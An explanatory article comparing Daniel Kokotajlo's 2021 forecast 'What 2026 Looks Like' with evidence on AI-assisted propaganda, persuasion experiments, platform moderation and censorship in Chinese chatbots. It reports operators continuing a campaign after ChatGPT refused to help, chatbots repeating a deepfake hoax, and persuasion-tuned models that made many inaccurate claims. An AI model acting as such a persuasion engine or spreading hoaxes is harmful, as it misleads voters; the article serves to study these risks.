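# "What 2026 Looks Like": its predictions of AI propaganda, censorship and a divided internet

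## The 2021 story and what it predicted about information

*What 2026 looks like* is an imagined history of artificial intelligence from 2022 to 2026, which Daniel Kokotajlo posted on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021. Most of it covers the technology and the business around it, including the size and cost of models and the supply of chips. But long stretches of the chapters for 2024 and 2026 deal with what happens to news and public opinion once machines can write. In 2021, machines could barely write. ChatGPT was more than a year away, and the best-known language model (a system that learns to predict text and can therefore produce it) was GPT-3, which few people outside the field had tried.

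Kokotajlo was then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He joined OpenAI about a year later and left in 2024 after a public falling-out. He later founded the AI Futures Project. Scott Alexander presented the group's forecast, *AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025).

### One path, a year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. The 2026 chapter therefore describes what he found plausible if 2022 to 2025 had gone as written, not his unconditional forecast for 2026. He worked forwards to avoid choosing an ending and arranging events to reach it, as most stories about the future do.

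Kokotajlo attached no probabilities to the events, and a long chain of likely events is unlikely. Suppose a story makes 35 independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true. On average 28 will come true, but the chance that all 35 do is 0.8³⁵, about 1 in 2,500. Kokotajlo knew this and wrote that he expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from his path. He admitted to making things up for the sake of detail. He added that anyone who later held the divergence against him should produce their own story from 2021, just as detailed and more accurate.

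The original title, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*, sounded more confident. It still appears on a copy posted the next day on the Effective Altruism Forum. A whole story can't strictly be a median, but the word suggests that he meant the pace to be neither faster nor slower than he expected.

### The predictions

These are the main things that happen to information in the 2024 chapter:

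- Russia and other states spend more on online propaganda, and language models let them turn out far more of it for the money. Much of the political content on Twitter, Reddit and similar sites owes its reach to AI-enabled astroturfing, the use of fake or paid accounts to make a view look like spontaneous public support.
- Publishers fine-tune language models on their own data (that is, they train a finished model further) to get better headlines and opening paragraphs to test. Some models learn from polls that show whether a text moved its readers towards a chosen opinion. Political campaigns do this a lot before the US election, which Kamala Harris wins in the story. The first major use had been against vaccine hesitancy, in 2022.
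- Content moderation, meaning a platform's removal, labelling or down-ranking of posts, grows wider and more automatic. Neural networks read posts and memes for hate speech, toxicity and a list of other things that keeps getting longer. One newsfeed algorithm earns part of its reward by lowering the chance that a user will write something censorable in the next 48 hours.
- Chatbots no longer change the subject when politics comes up. They "nudge" people, and their training rewards them partly for bringing the user round to better views.
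- China and various other countries pursue all this with more enthusiasm than the West, and the Chinese Communist Party privately brings forward its estimate of when it can safely annex Taiwan.

By 2026 the story has moved on to the shape of the internet as a whole:

- Propaganda tools have improved surprisingly fast. Laws against them are patchy and often badly enforced: a rule may bind Facebook and leave out the *New York Times*, or bind advertisers and leave out political campaigns.
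- Many small filter bubbles, in which people mostly meet views they already hold, give way to a few very big ones.
- Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" set of internet services, with its own email program, social network, payment processor and news aggregator. It is full of bugs, and its censorship and propaganda are years behind the best.
- The internet consists of four "territories", each under its own regime of censorship and propaganda. One belongs to the Western Left, one to the Western Right, one to the Chinese Communist Party and one to Putin. Most people mostly stay inside one territory and take on its opinions, without feeling that they have done so.
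- Chatbots repeat a party line, the set of political answers that their makers want from them. A chatbot offends some group, screenshots spread, the company adjusts the training, and the cycle starts again. The chatbots of the Western Right, China and Russia hold different opinions and are generally less advanced.

### Why he expected this

The argument starts with the cost of influence operations, which are coordinated attempts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. These operations used to need people to write the posts. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization Kokotajlo gives as his example, paid staff to post under false names. A language model can write posts for almost nothing, so the same budget buys many more of them.

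Being able to generate text cheaply increases the volume of propaganda but doesn't make it more persuasive. Kokotajlo predicted that it would become more persuasive through an extension of A/B testing, which websites already used. In an A/B test, an editor shows one headline to a random half of readers and another to the rest, then keeps whichever gets more clicks. A language model can write a hundred headlines instead of two, and training it on the results can improve the next hundred. Clicks are then the reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to raise. The same method can train a model to persuade if the score comes from a poll instead of clicks. One random group reads a text, that group and a second one are asked what they think about opinion X, and the difference between their answers is the score.

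Much depends on that swap, which is harder to make than it looks. A click arrives in seconds and is easy to record, whereas a change of mind takes a survey to detect and may fade by the following week. Collier (2026) reviewed the predictions with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, and they discussed this obstacle. A company would need to know whether it was really influencing someone, and know it soon enough to train on the answer.

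In the story, the internet divides because large models are expensive to build and require rare skills. A startup is more likely to use Google's model than train its own, and it then accepts Google's rules about what people may say and which ideas they hear most. The number of separate sets of rules therefore falls towards the number of organisations that can afford to build the models. It also falls because large ideologies spread more easily than small ones. People who can't stand the prevailing rules leave and set up their own services, which are worse because they have less money and talent behind them. All this requires the maker's politics to be built into the model in a way that customers can't easily remove, which Kokotajlo took for granted.

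He was also extending a political trend. He told Collier that many tech companies in 2021 seemed to him to be openly on the left and ready to use moderation to influence debate. He supposed that they would continue, that AI would make them better at it, and that their opponents would build their own spaces. Even at the time, he was vague about how much of the result to attribute to AI. In the 2026 chapter, the frightening effects continue trends that are years or decades old, and the pace picks up "perhaps because AI is helping".

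About nine months before the story, Kokotajlo (2020) expected something milder in *Persuasion Tools*. He thought persuasion tools and defences against them would improve slowly, and that society would get worse at working out what is true, though not massively worse. He didn't rule out more extreme outcomes. The essay also contains an early version of the idea behind the four territories, which is that the richest ideologies would have the best tools, so the world would end up with fewer and stronger ideologies.

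The two pieces don't flatly contradict each other, since one is a general judgment and the other describes a single possible path. Still, people in the story look back on 2021 as "the golden days" and call it a miracle that the United States has avoided civil war, which is hard to count as a forecast of moderate decline.

### Verdicts so far

Kokotajlo soon became less confident in these predictions. In a reply to a reader under the story, he conceded that predicting a complete right-wing set of internet services by 2024 was probably too bold, and that most of the Western right would probably still be on Facebook. In a note added soon after ChatGPT came out, he wrote that he was "a bit less concerned" about AI propaganda but didn't quite know why, and that he might just be in a more optimistic mood. He later commented that censorship had not advanced as quickly as in the story and that he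 had been mostly wrong about it.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a LessWrong post from February 2025, was the first systematic grading of the story's predictions. It graded 35 claims from the chapters for 2022 to 2024.

| Verdict | 2022 chapter | 2023 chapter | 2024 chapter | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly correct or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
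| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Claims marked | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

(The original prints totals of 8 partly correct and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.)

For a story this detailed, 19 hits out of 35 is a strong result. But the share of hits falls from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024, the year the propaganda starts in the story, and five of the seven outright misses are from 2024. The grader expected some decline for later years and also had the impression, from skimming the list, that claims about technology had done better than claims about society, but gave no count to support this. In the grader's opinion, the two worst misses were the predictions that the hype around AI would fade and that the chip shortage would ease, neither of which is about information.

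The marks for social claims should be treated with some caution. The grader spent about an hour on the whole list, relying mostly on intuition and a few quick searches. That may be enough to check the size of a training run, for which someone has published a figure, but it is not enough to judge whether newsfeeds nudge people away from hate speech, which was one of the claims on the list. The list also left out the claim that vaccine campaigns would be the first big users of AI persuasion, which turned up when the grader tried a language model on the same task.

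Two months later, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's forecast on Astral Codex Ten, "He got it all right." He then listed the exceptions, including that a "rise in AI-generated propaganda failed to materialize." Alexander had been volunteering on *AI 2027* and was introducing it to his readers, so he had a strong reason to make the earlier story look good. That gives the exception more weight than the praise, although he cited no evidence for either.

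In a comment under the 2025 grading, Kokotajlo said, half-jokingly, that the prediction about the Mormons "totally didn't happen", but that perhaps the story was more or less on track because Elon Musk had bought Twitter and Donald Trump had created Truth Social. But he noted that plenty of leftists were still on Twitter.

He was blunter when Collier interviewed him in 2026. "I think I basically missed this," he said of the propaganda, which had happened less than he had feared. His usual explanation was that governments, companies and campaigns had been slow to adopt the technology, but he had begun to doubt this and put more weight on politics. He said that steering public debate had become uncool for tech companies, and that some had switched to supporting Trump while others had become more explicitly neutral. If the split between X (the former Twitter) and its rival Bluesky had gone further,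 he would have counted the prediction of a divided internet as correct. Collier objected that in the story people sort themselves into camps because AI has made the internet much easier to personalise and censor, and that this "basically did not happen", regardless of the rival platforms.

Yet in the same conversation Kokotajlo said there were "huge error bars" on the effect of bots on political debate. It might be as large as he had forecast without anyone realising, he said, or it might be negligible. Bot farm operators don't publish their results, and the platforms that could measure the damage don't share their data. Similarly, he said, a company that wanted to shift its users' politics would tilt its chatbot very slightly, and outsiders reading the answers might never notice; they would have to measure the effect on users. He didn't believe any company was doing this, partly because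 no whistleblower had come forward.

He is right that the data are scarce. But if outsiders can't tell whether the effect is huge or absent, it can't count in the story's favour either.

### Splitting a claim before grading it

People disagree partly because they graded different things. Alexander judged whether propaganda had noticeably increased, Kokotajlo how large the increase was compared with his fears, and Collier whether AI caused the changes that did occur. A single sentence of the story can be right on one of these questions and wrong on another, so each claim's direction, size, date and cause need separate grades.

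Take the sentence about astroturfing in 2024. It begins with a premise, that most of America gets its news from Twitter, Reddit and the like, and the premise is shaky. The researcher Katja Grace pointed out that many Americans over 40 rely on television, radio and print, and that many who read news online go straight to news sites. Kokotajlo added her correction to the post and said he didn't know whether social media would pass 50% by 2024. The rest of the sentence is the prediction proper: "much of the politically-relevant content there is boosted by AI-enabled astroturfing". It comes apart like this:

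- The direction is up. Fake accounts that run on AI push more political content at Americans than they did in 2021. A handful of well-documented networks would be enough to show it.
- The size is "much of" the political content on these sites. Kokotajlo gave no figure, but one network, or ten, would not amount to "much". The share has to be a share of what people actually see, because a thousand bot posts that nobody opens boost nothing.
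- The date is 2024. A surge in 2026 would make the sentence early, which is a smaller fault than being wrong.
- The cause is AI. If a room full of paid staff would have given the same posts the same reach, then AI changed the wage bill of the operation and not what Americans read.

A claim is correct if its direction, size, date and cause all hold. It is partly correct if the direction holds but the size, date or cause does not. The direction is the easiest part to get right, since almost everything to do with AI has grown since 2021. A claim is wrong if the thing didn't happen, or happened on a vastly different scale from the one in the story. If only bot farms and platforms have the deciding evidence and they won't release it, the claim is graded as impossible to judge.

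## AI-assisted propaganda and persuasion

Most public evidence about AI in influence operations comes from AI companies that have caught customers using their products this way. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rates many of them on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at the company, devised in 2020. The scale measures how far an operation's material spreads, so a high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. At step 1, the material stays on one platform and only the operation's own accounts share it. By step 3, it has reached some real communities on several platforms. At step 4 it gets into the news media, at step 5 a prominent person takes it up, and step 6 means violence or a change of policy.

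### Three operations and their reach

The largest recent operation by headcount is Chinese. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports mentioned 300 operators in one province, similar teams in others, and thousands of fake accounts. They also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

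In October 2025 this user asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a report, and the campaign had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found a YouTube channel whose most popular video had four views, posts on X that mostly drew no reaction, and a meme on the Japanese art site Pixiv that had done better than the rest, with 108 views. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

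The wider effort did little better. One status update reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments.

But some of this work could do harm without an audience. The operators described goading the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but in late November 2025 X was restricting Hui's account, and fake accounts with his name and picture filled the search results. Other operators reportedly posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident. View counts can't measure this kind of harm, which is closer to censorship than to the mass persuasion in the 2021 story.

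Unlike the Chinese operation, the Russian one attracted attention. On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting began in Texas, an account on X posted a video of a man who accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate and a former teacher, of abusing him when he was a pupil. The video was probably AI-generated. It had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The man whose identity the video used told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the person in it. The research company Graphika traced the video to Storm-1516, a group that DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) links to Russian military intelligence.

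How the video spread so widely is less certain. Shalev (2026), in the partisan newsletter post *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, reported that fifteen bots shared it at once and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. If so, the operation relied on an existing audience. Storm-1516 had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024 and has a long record of fake whistleblower videos, some of them deepfakes. An actor could have read the same lines, so AI probably made the fake witness cheaper to produce but wasn't essential. A view on X means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and no one has shown that the video changed any votes.

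The Iranian operation, one of two covered in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write the pitches, and got almost 100 pieces published, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The pieces ran in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that a small Florida newspaper ran a column under one of the invented names.

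The fake authors' work was published under very different conditions. Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of them, which suggests it failed to check them properly. The posts on the American site Daily Kos were in a community section where anyone can sign up and publish without prior review, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported. An outlet's follower count also does not show how many people read a given article.

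The same operators also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments. Most got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the operators hid this in their internal reports by counting the views of the posts they had commented on instead of the views of their comments. OpenAI put the articles at step 4 of the scale and the comments at step 2.

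### What AI added

The Iranian case is a useful comparison because the operators and the chatbot were the same and only the channel changed. OpenAI noticed something similar in a Russian network around Rybar, a brand with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. Some posts that the network generated in a single batch got tens of thousands of views, while others got almost none. OpenAI concluded that AI-written text was not the decisive factor and that the popularity of the posting accounts probably mattered more. This isn't a controlled experiment, since popular accounts differ from unpopular ones in many ways. But it fits what Nimmo said in a 2024 story carried by LAist, that AI helps with volume and translation but does little to get the result in front of people.

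The widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found, the Russian one in its October report, used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork, such as memos to the operators' bosses. In one memo, the operators took credit for a forged email, a technique much older than ChatGPT. The email, supposedly from an education authority in Lima, told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring the nationalist Stepan Bandera, and at least one school did. Newspapers in Peru and Poland covered it and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded, so OpenAI rated the operation at step 5, the first it had placed at that level.

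AI did help the Iranians by making fluent English easier to produce. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write prose that legitimate outlets accepted. But Russia had already used a false persona to place articles in several alternative American news sites in 2016, well before ChatGPT.

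OpenAI's other cases from 2026 were smaller. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers Chinese accounts that complained about data centres and tariffs and drew almost no engagement (step 1). *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a fake institute with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Investigators sampled 36 articles from its website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The campaign used ChatGPT to write the social media posts promoting the institute, but few people saw them. It reached the low end of step 3.

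All this evidence is biased because OpenAI sees only the operations that use ChatGPT. A competent spy agency has good reasons not to share secret reports with an American company, and the Takaichi campaign shows how easily an operation can continue without ChatGPT. OpenAI also needs data centres, so it benefits if opposition to them looks Chinese. It did concede in its report, however, that the public concerns were real and that the campaign had not shifted opinion.

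Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes a domestic example, a site called The Wire by Acutus. Its AI-generated articles attacked critics of the AI industry, and a "reporter" named Michael Chen emailed an advocacy group for comment. Model Republic found links between the site and a consultancy at the centre of what it calls OpenAI's political operation, and inferred that a super PAC (a political spending group) tied to OpenAI was probably funding the site.

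### Chatbots as a channel

The Talarico video was new in that AI products repeated its false accusation. In tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, Google's Gemini, its AI Overview search summaries and Microsoft's Copilot all did so when asked about it the morning after the video appeared. AI Overview attached citations that didn't mention the matter. Jessica Brandt, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that a chatbot's answer has an authority that a post lacks. She also said it wasn't clear that Storm-1516 had targeted the chatbots, which may have picked up the story by accident.

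The likely explanation is what researchers call a data void. A chatbot with web search relies on the pages it can find, and in the first hours of a hoax almost every page on the subject repeats the hoax. Two other tests fit this explanation. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Fact-checks were easy to find by then, and all of the chatbots rejected the premise. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested topics chosen because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven answers out of ten. Because of how the topics were chosen, this figure can't be read as an error rate for ordinary questions.

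Few people are exposed to AI persuasion through chatbots alone, since Pew Research Center found that 8% of US adults use chatbots for election information. Google's AI Overviews are probably the larger worry, because they appear above ordinary search results whether or not the user wanted an AI's answer.

### Models rewarded for changing minds

In the 2021 story, models become more persuasive because developers train them on polls of their readers. Researchers have since tried nearly the same method. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and some of them talked with a model that argued for it. The study measured persuasion as the difference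 between their later ratings and those of a control group.

The team trained a second model, called a reward model, on past conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This added roughly two points on average in one experiment and less than one point in another, which used stronger commercial models. The biggest relative gain from this kind of training was 51%, and it allowed a small open-weight model to persuade about as well as a much larger commercial one. Telling a model to use many facts and pieces of evidence also helped a lot, while tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point.

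When everything was tuned for persuasion, the effect reached about 16 points, and about 26 among people who initially disagreed. But around 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. In general, the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less truthful. The models persuaded people by quickly producing many checkable claims, and the quality of the claims fell as their number rose.

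Effects on choices between candidates were smaller in the United States. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., *Nature*, 2025), about 2,300 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is roughly four times the usual effect of video advertisements tested in earlier presidential elections. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted by around 10 points.

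These are large effects for political persuasion, but they come from participants who were paid to spend several minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. A campaign has to find people willing to do that without pay. If a chatbot moved each person it talked to by 4 points, and 2% of the electorate talked to it, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.08 points. Hackenburg's team found that roughly 40% of the effect remained after a month, which would reduce the shift to about 0.03 points. Real voters would also hear from the other side during that month.

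In *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose to democratic societies*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with about $100 for traditional campaigning. They also judged that traditional methods were still much easier to scale up. Chatbots therefore have a modest cost advantage, but it depends on finding enough people willing to listen, which no campaign has yet shown it can do.

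None of the three operations above relied on long conversations with voters. The closest match to the story's feedback loop is a Chinese contractor's plan, described in OpenAI's June report, for "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences" on Facebook. Marketers have done this kind of testing for years, and there is no sign that the contractor trained a model on the results.

### Campaign advertising and the law

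American campaigns have used AI openly in 2026, mostly to make their opponents look bad. Talarico was a frequent target well before Russians targeted him. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) reported that in March the Senate Republicans' campaign arm released an advertisement in which a computer-generated Talarico smiles and talks to the camera in front of a Texas flag. It ran for more than a minute, and Dale, in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*, called it the first from the national party organisation to show a fake candidate talking so realistically for so long. In June, PolitiFact counted six AI-generated advertisements by the group Citizens for Sanity that mocked him.

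These videos show that the tools have improved quickly. A party committee wrote an attack ad and used AI to spend less on actors. The videos don't show astroturfing, because the sponsors were known, or a model learning from voters' reactions.

The laws that might restrain this are as uneven as the story predicted. A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to harm a candidate or influence the result. The law did not cover the Republican advertisement, which came out more than seven months before the November vote. The Storm-1516 video came out within the 30 days, but Texas has little hope of prosecuting people in Russia. California passed a law requiring large platforms to block or label election deepfakes, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 because federal law protects platforms from liability for what users post.

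From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring people who publish deepfakes, or AI-written text on matters of public interest, to disclose that the material is AI-generated. Text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Iranian articles would have had a good claim to that exemption, since editors had accepted many of them.

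### Overblown, hidden or still to come

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay have argued for years that the alarm is excessive. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), written with Hugo Mercier, they pointed out that the internet already holds far more misinformation than people want to read. Most people see little of it, and a small minority seeks it out. If demand limits consumption, making misinformation cheaper to produce won't change much. The four views on YouTube are close to what we would expect if they are right.

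The argument about demand for misinformation applies less well to the Talarico case, because someone who asks a search engine whether a candidate has faced an accusation gets misinformation without looking for it. Astroturfing also doesn't depend on demand in quite the same way, since fake supporters can mislead people who only glance at the numbers.

Others think the important operations haven't been caught. In 2025 Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University publicised around 400 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. The documents describe a system that collects social media data, profiles individuals and produces posts tailored to them. GoLaxy had files on 117 members of Congress and over 2,000 other prominent Americans. The company denied the account, and the documents don't establish that it ran a campaign in the United States.

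*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a 2026 paper in *Science* by Schroeder and colleagues, describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, join online communities, coordinate with one another and constantly test which messages work. Current models could do much of this. The paper mainly warns about what such swarms could do, and it doesn't document one that has changed an election.

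Outsiders have now seen internal figures from two operations, and these figures count against the hidden-effect view. The people who wrote them had every reason to impress their superiors, yet the results were poor. The Chinese unit reported that more than 99% of its posts had failed to take off, and the Iranians had to rely on other people's view counts. Better operations may exist, and a swarm built on the models of late 2026 might do far better than either. But Simon and Altay have the stronger case for the period the 2021 story covers.

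| Claim in the 2021 story | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States spend more on propaganda and use language models to produce more of it for the money | Partly correct | Several states use the models; reliable figures for budgets and savings are missing |
| By 2024, AI astroturfing boosts much of the political content on social media | Cannot be judged | The known networks are far too small, but only the platforms could measure the total |
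| Models learn to persuade from polls of their readers | Partly correct | Researchers made it work in 2025, later than in the story and with modest gains |
| Campaigns do this a lot before the 2024 US election | Wrong | Widespread use would have involved many vendors and staff, and no public trace of it has emerged |
| Propaganda tools have improved surprisingly fast by 2026 | Correct | Fake video and persuasive chatbots are both much better, though reach has not kept pace |
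| Laws against them are patchy and often badly enforced | Correct | Time limits, exemptions, court defeats and foreign culprits all leave gaps |

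## Censorship and the political control of chatbots

In the 2021 story, Western platforms censor more every year, using neural networks to check posts against a growing list of offences. The biggest American platforms have mostly done the reverse. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, he reinstated avowed white supremacists and cut much of the staff who dealt with abuse, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, followed in January 2025. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, loosened its rules on what people may say about immigration and gender, and limited its automated searches to serious violations, such as terrorism and fraud. Mark Zuckerberg admitted that the changes meant Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

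Meta already had the technology to scan nearly everything and decided to use it less. Kokotajlo had expected better tools to lead to more censorship, but a lack of tools had never limited the companies. His later explanation, that favouring the left went out of fashion in the industry, fits the timing, because Meta made its announcement 13 days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. The story assumed that Kamala Harris would win in 2024, and under her government Meta might have kept its old rules. But Musk made his changes at X while Joe Biden was president, so the election can't be the whole explanation.

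No one has shown that a platform runs anything like the story's newsfeed, which is rewarded for keeping users from writing censorable posts. The closest thing in public use was a Twitter prompt that was much more open about its purpose. From 2021, it asked people who were about to post something offensive whether they wanted to reconsider, and in the company's own experiment it cut offensive tweets by 6%. X's ranking code, published in 2023, favours posts that are likely to get a reply, whether or not the reply is polite.

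A feed can change how people feel, though. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to move hostile partisan posts lower in the X feeds of about 1,200 volunteers. After ten days, the volunteers felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale.

### China's rules for chatbots

Events in China have matched the story much more closely. The Chinese government has long left censorship to companies, which must enforce the state's limits or risk fines and closure. In August 2023, interim measures on generative AI extended this system to chatbots. Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that the measures require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bar it from producing content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. A company whose chatbot could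 influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

A national standard that took effect that month sets numerical requirements based on these principles. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another. The second list includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse every question about China.

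Developers can comply at three stages. They can filter the training data; under the standard, they should reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. They can fine-tune the model on examples of approved answers and refusals. They can also add a filter to the running service that blocks a question before it reaches the model or removes an answer afterwards. Early users of DeepSeek's app saw it write about Tiananmen Square and then delete the text. The regulator checks these measures, and after a campaign in 2025 it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters.

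### What Chinese chatbots refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one of them that predated the 2023 measures. This suggests that the measures increased refusals, although one model is weak evidence. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese nuclear scientist.

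Most of those models are now old, but Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28% of those set in invented places. Kimi, for instance, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused when the request was set in China.

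The Chinese models also refused more requests to organise people (60%) than requests that only expressed an opinion (33%). They even refused 54% of requests to organise people in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that human censors were more concerned with people organising than with criticism. But the models were less selective than that research would predict, and refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the four models could tell the difference, and correctly labelled such criticism about 95% of the time when Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead.

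The models also avoided some requests without refusing them, for instance by sending the user to official channels. They did this in 23% of answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Chinese models also repeat propaganda. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. In an earlier test, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as American models did. CAISI has an interest in making American AI look good, but the academic studies are consistent with its findings.

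### How deep the control goes

In the *Asterisk* interview, Collier relayed a Chinese developer's view that the party's influence is "a crude external layer" and that the models underneath are much like any others. If that is right, the influence should disappear when someone else runs the model.

Some refusals appear to come from the service hosting a chatbot rather than from the model itself. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions about company reports on the service of its maker, Moonshot, but answered all 20 through another host. Some of the questions were about Nintendo and Ralph Lauren, so "crude" seems a fair description of the blocking. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes to some questions about Taiwan, which *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to a filter that stops questions before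 they reach the model.

But some of the control is in the weights, the model's trained parameters. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the censorship in DeepSeek-R1 as substantially learned in training, with filters on top. Outsiders can remove much of it. Within a month of R1's release, the American company Perplexity had retrained the model to answer the forbidden questions.

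Researchers disagree about how easily the control spreads to new models. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers building on Chinese models struggled to remove the party's guidance. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the American company CTGT trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that it didn't inherit the censorship. CTGT tested only one pair of models. It designed the new model for finance, so that model may have seen little political material in training.

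This weakens the story's argument that small companies must accept the politics of the model they borrow. With open weights, a company that notices the politics and has the skill can remove at least some of it, though companies that don't notice it will pass it on.

### Russia's chatbots

Researchers have tested Russian chatbots much less. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels and colleagues asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. They found refusals and omissions in all three groups, mostly aimed at the maker's home audience.

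Russian chatbots often simply avoid sensitive topics. GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sber, has a stock reply that conversations on some topics are temporarily restricted, and Yandex's assistant Alice has tended to suggest another subject when asked about the war in Ukraine. In "What 2026 Looks Like", Western chatbots stop doing this by 2024 because it bores people. Real Western chatbots have mostly stopped too, but avoidance still suits a company whose main concern is staying out of trouble with the state.

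### Grok and the cycle of offence

"What 2026 Looks Like" describes a cycle in which a chatbot causes offence, screenshots spread and the company adjusts the chatbot. Google went through this in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot generated images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and the company stopped it from generating images of people for months. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, went through the cycle several times in a few weeks.

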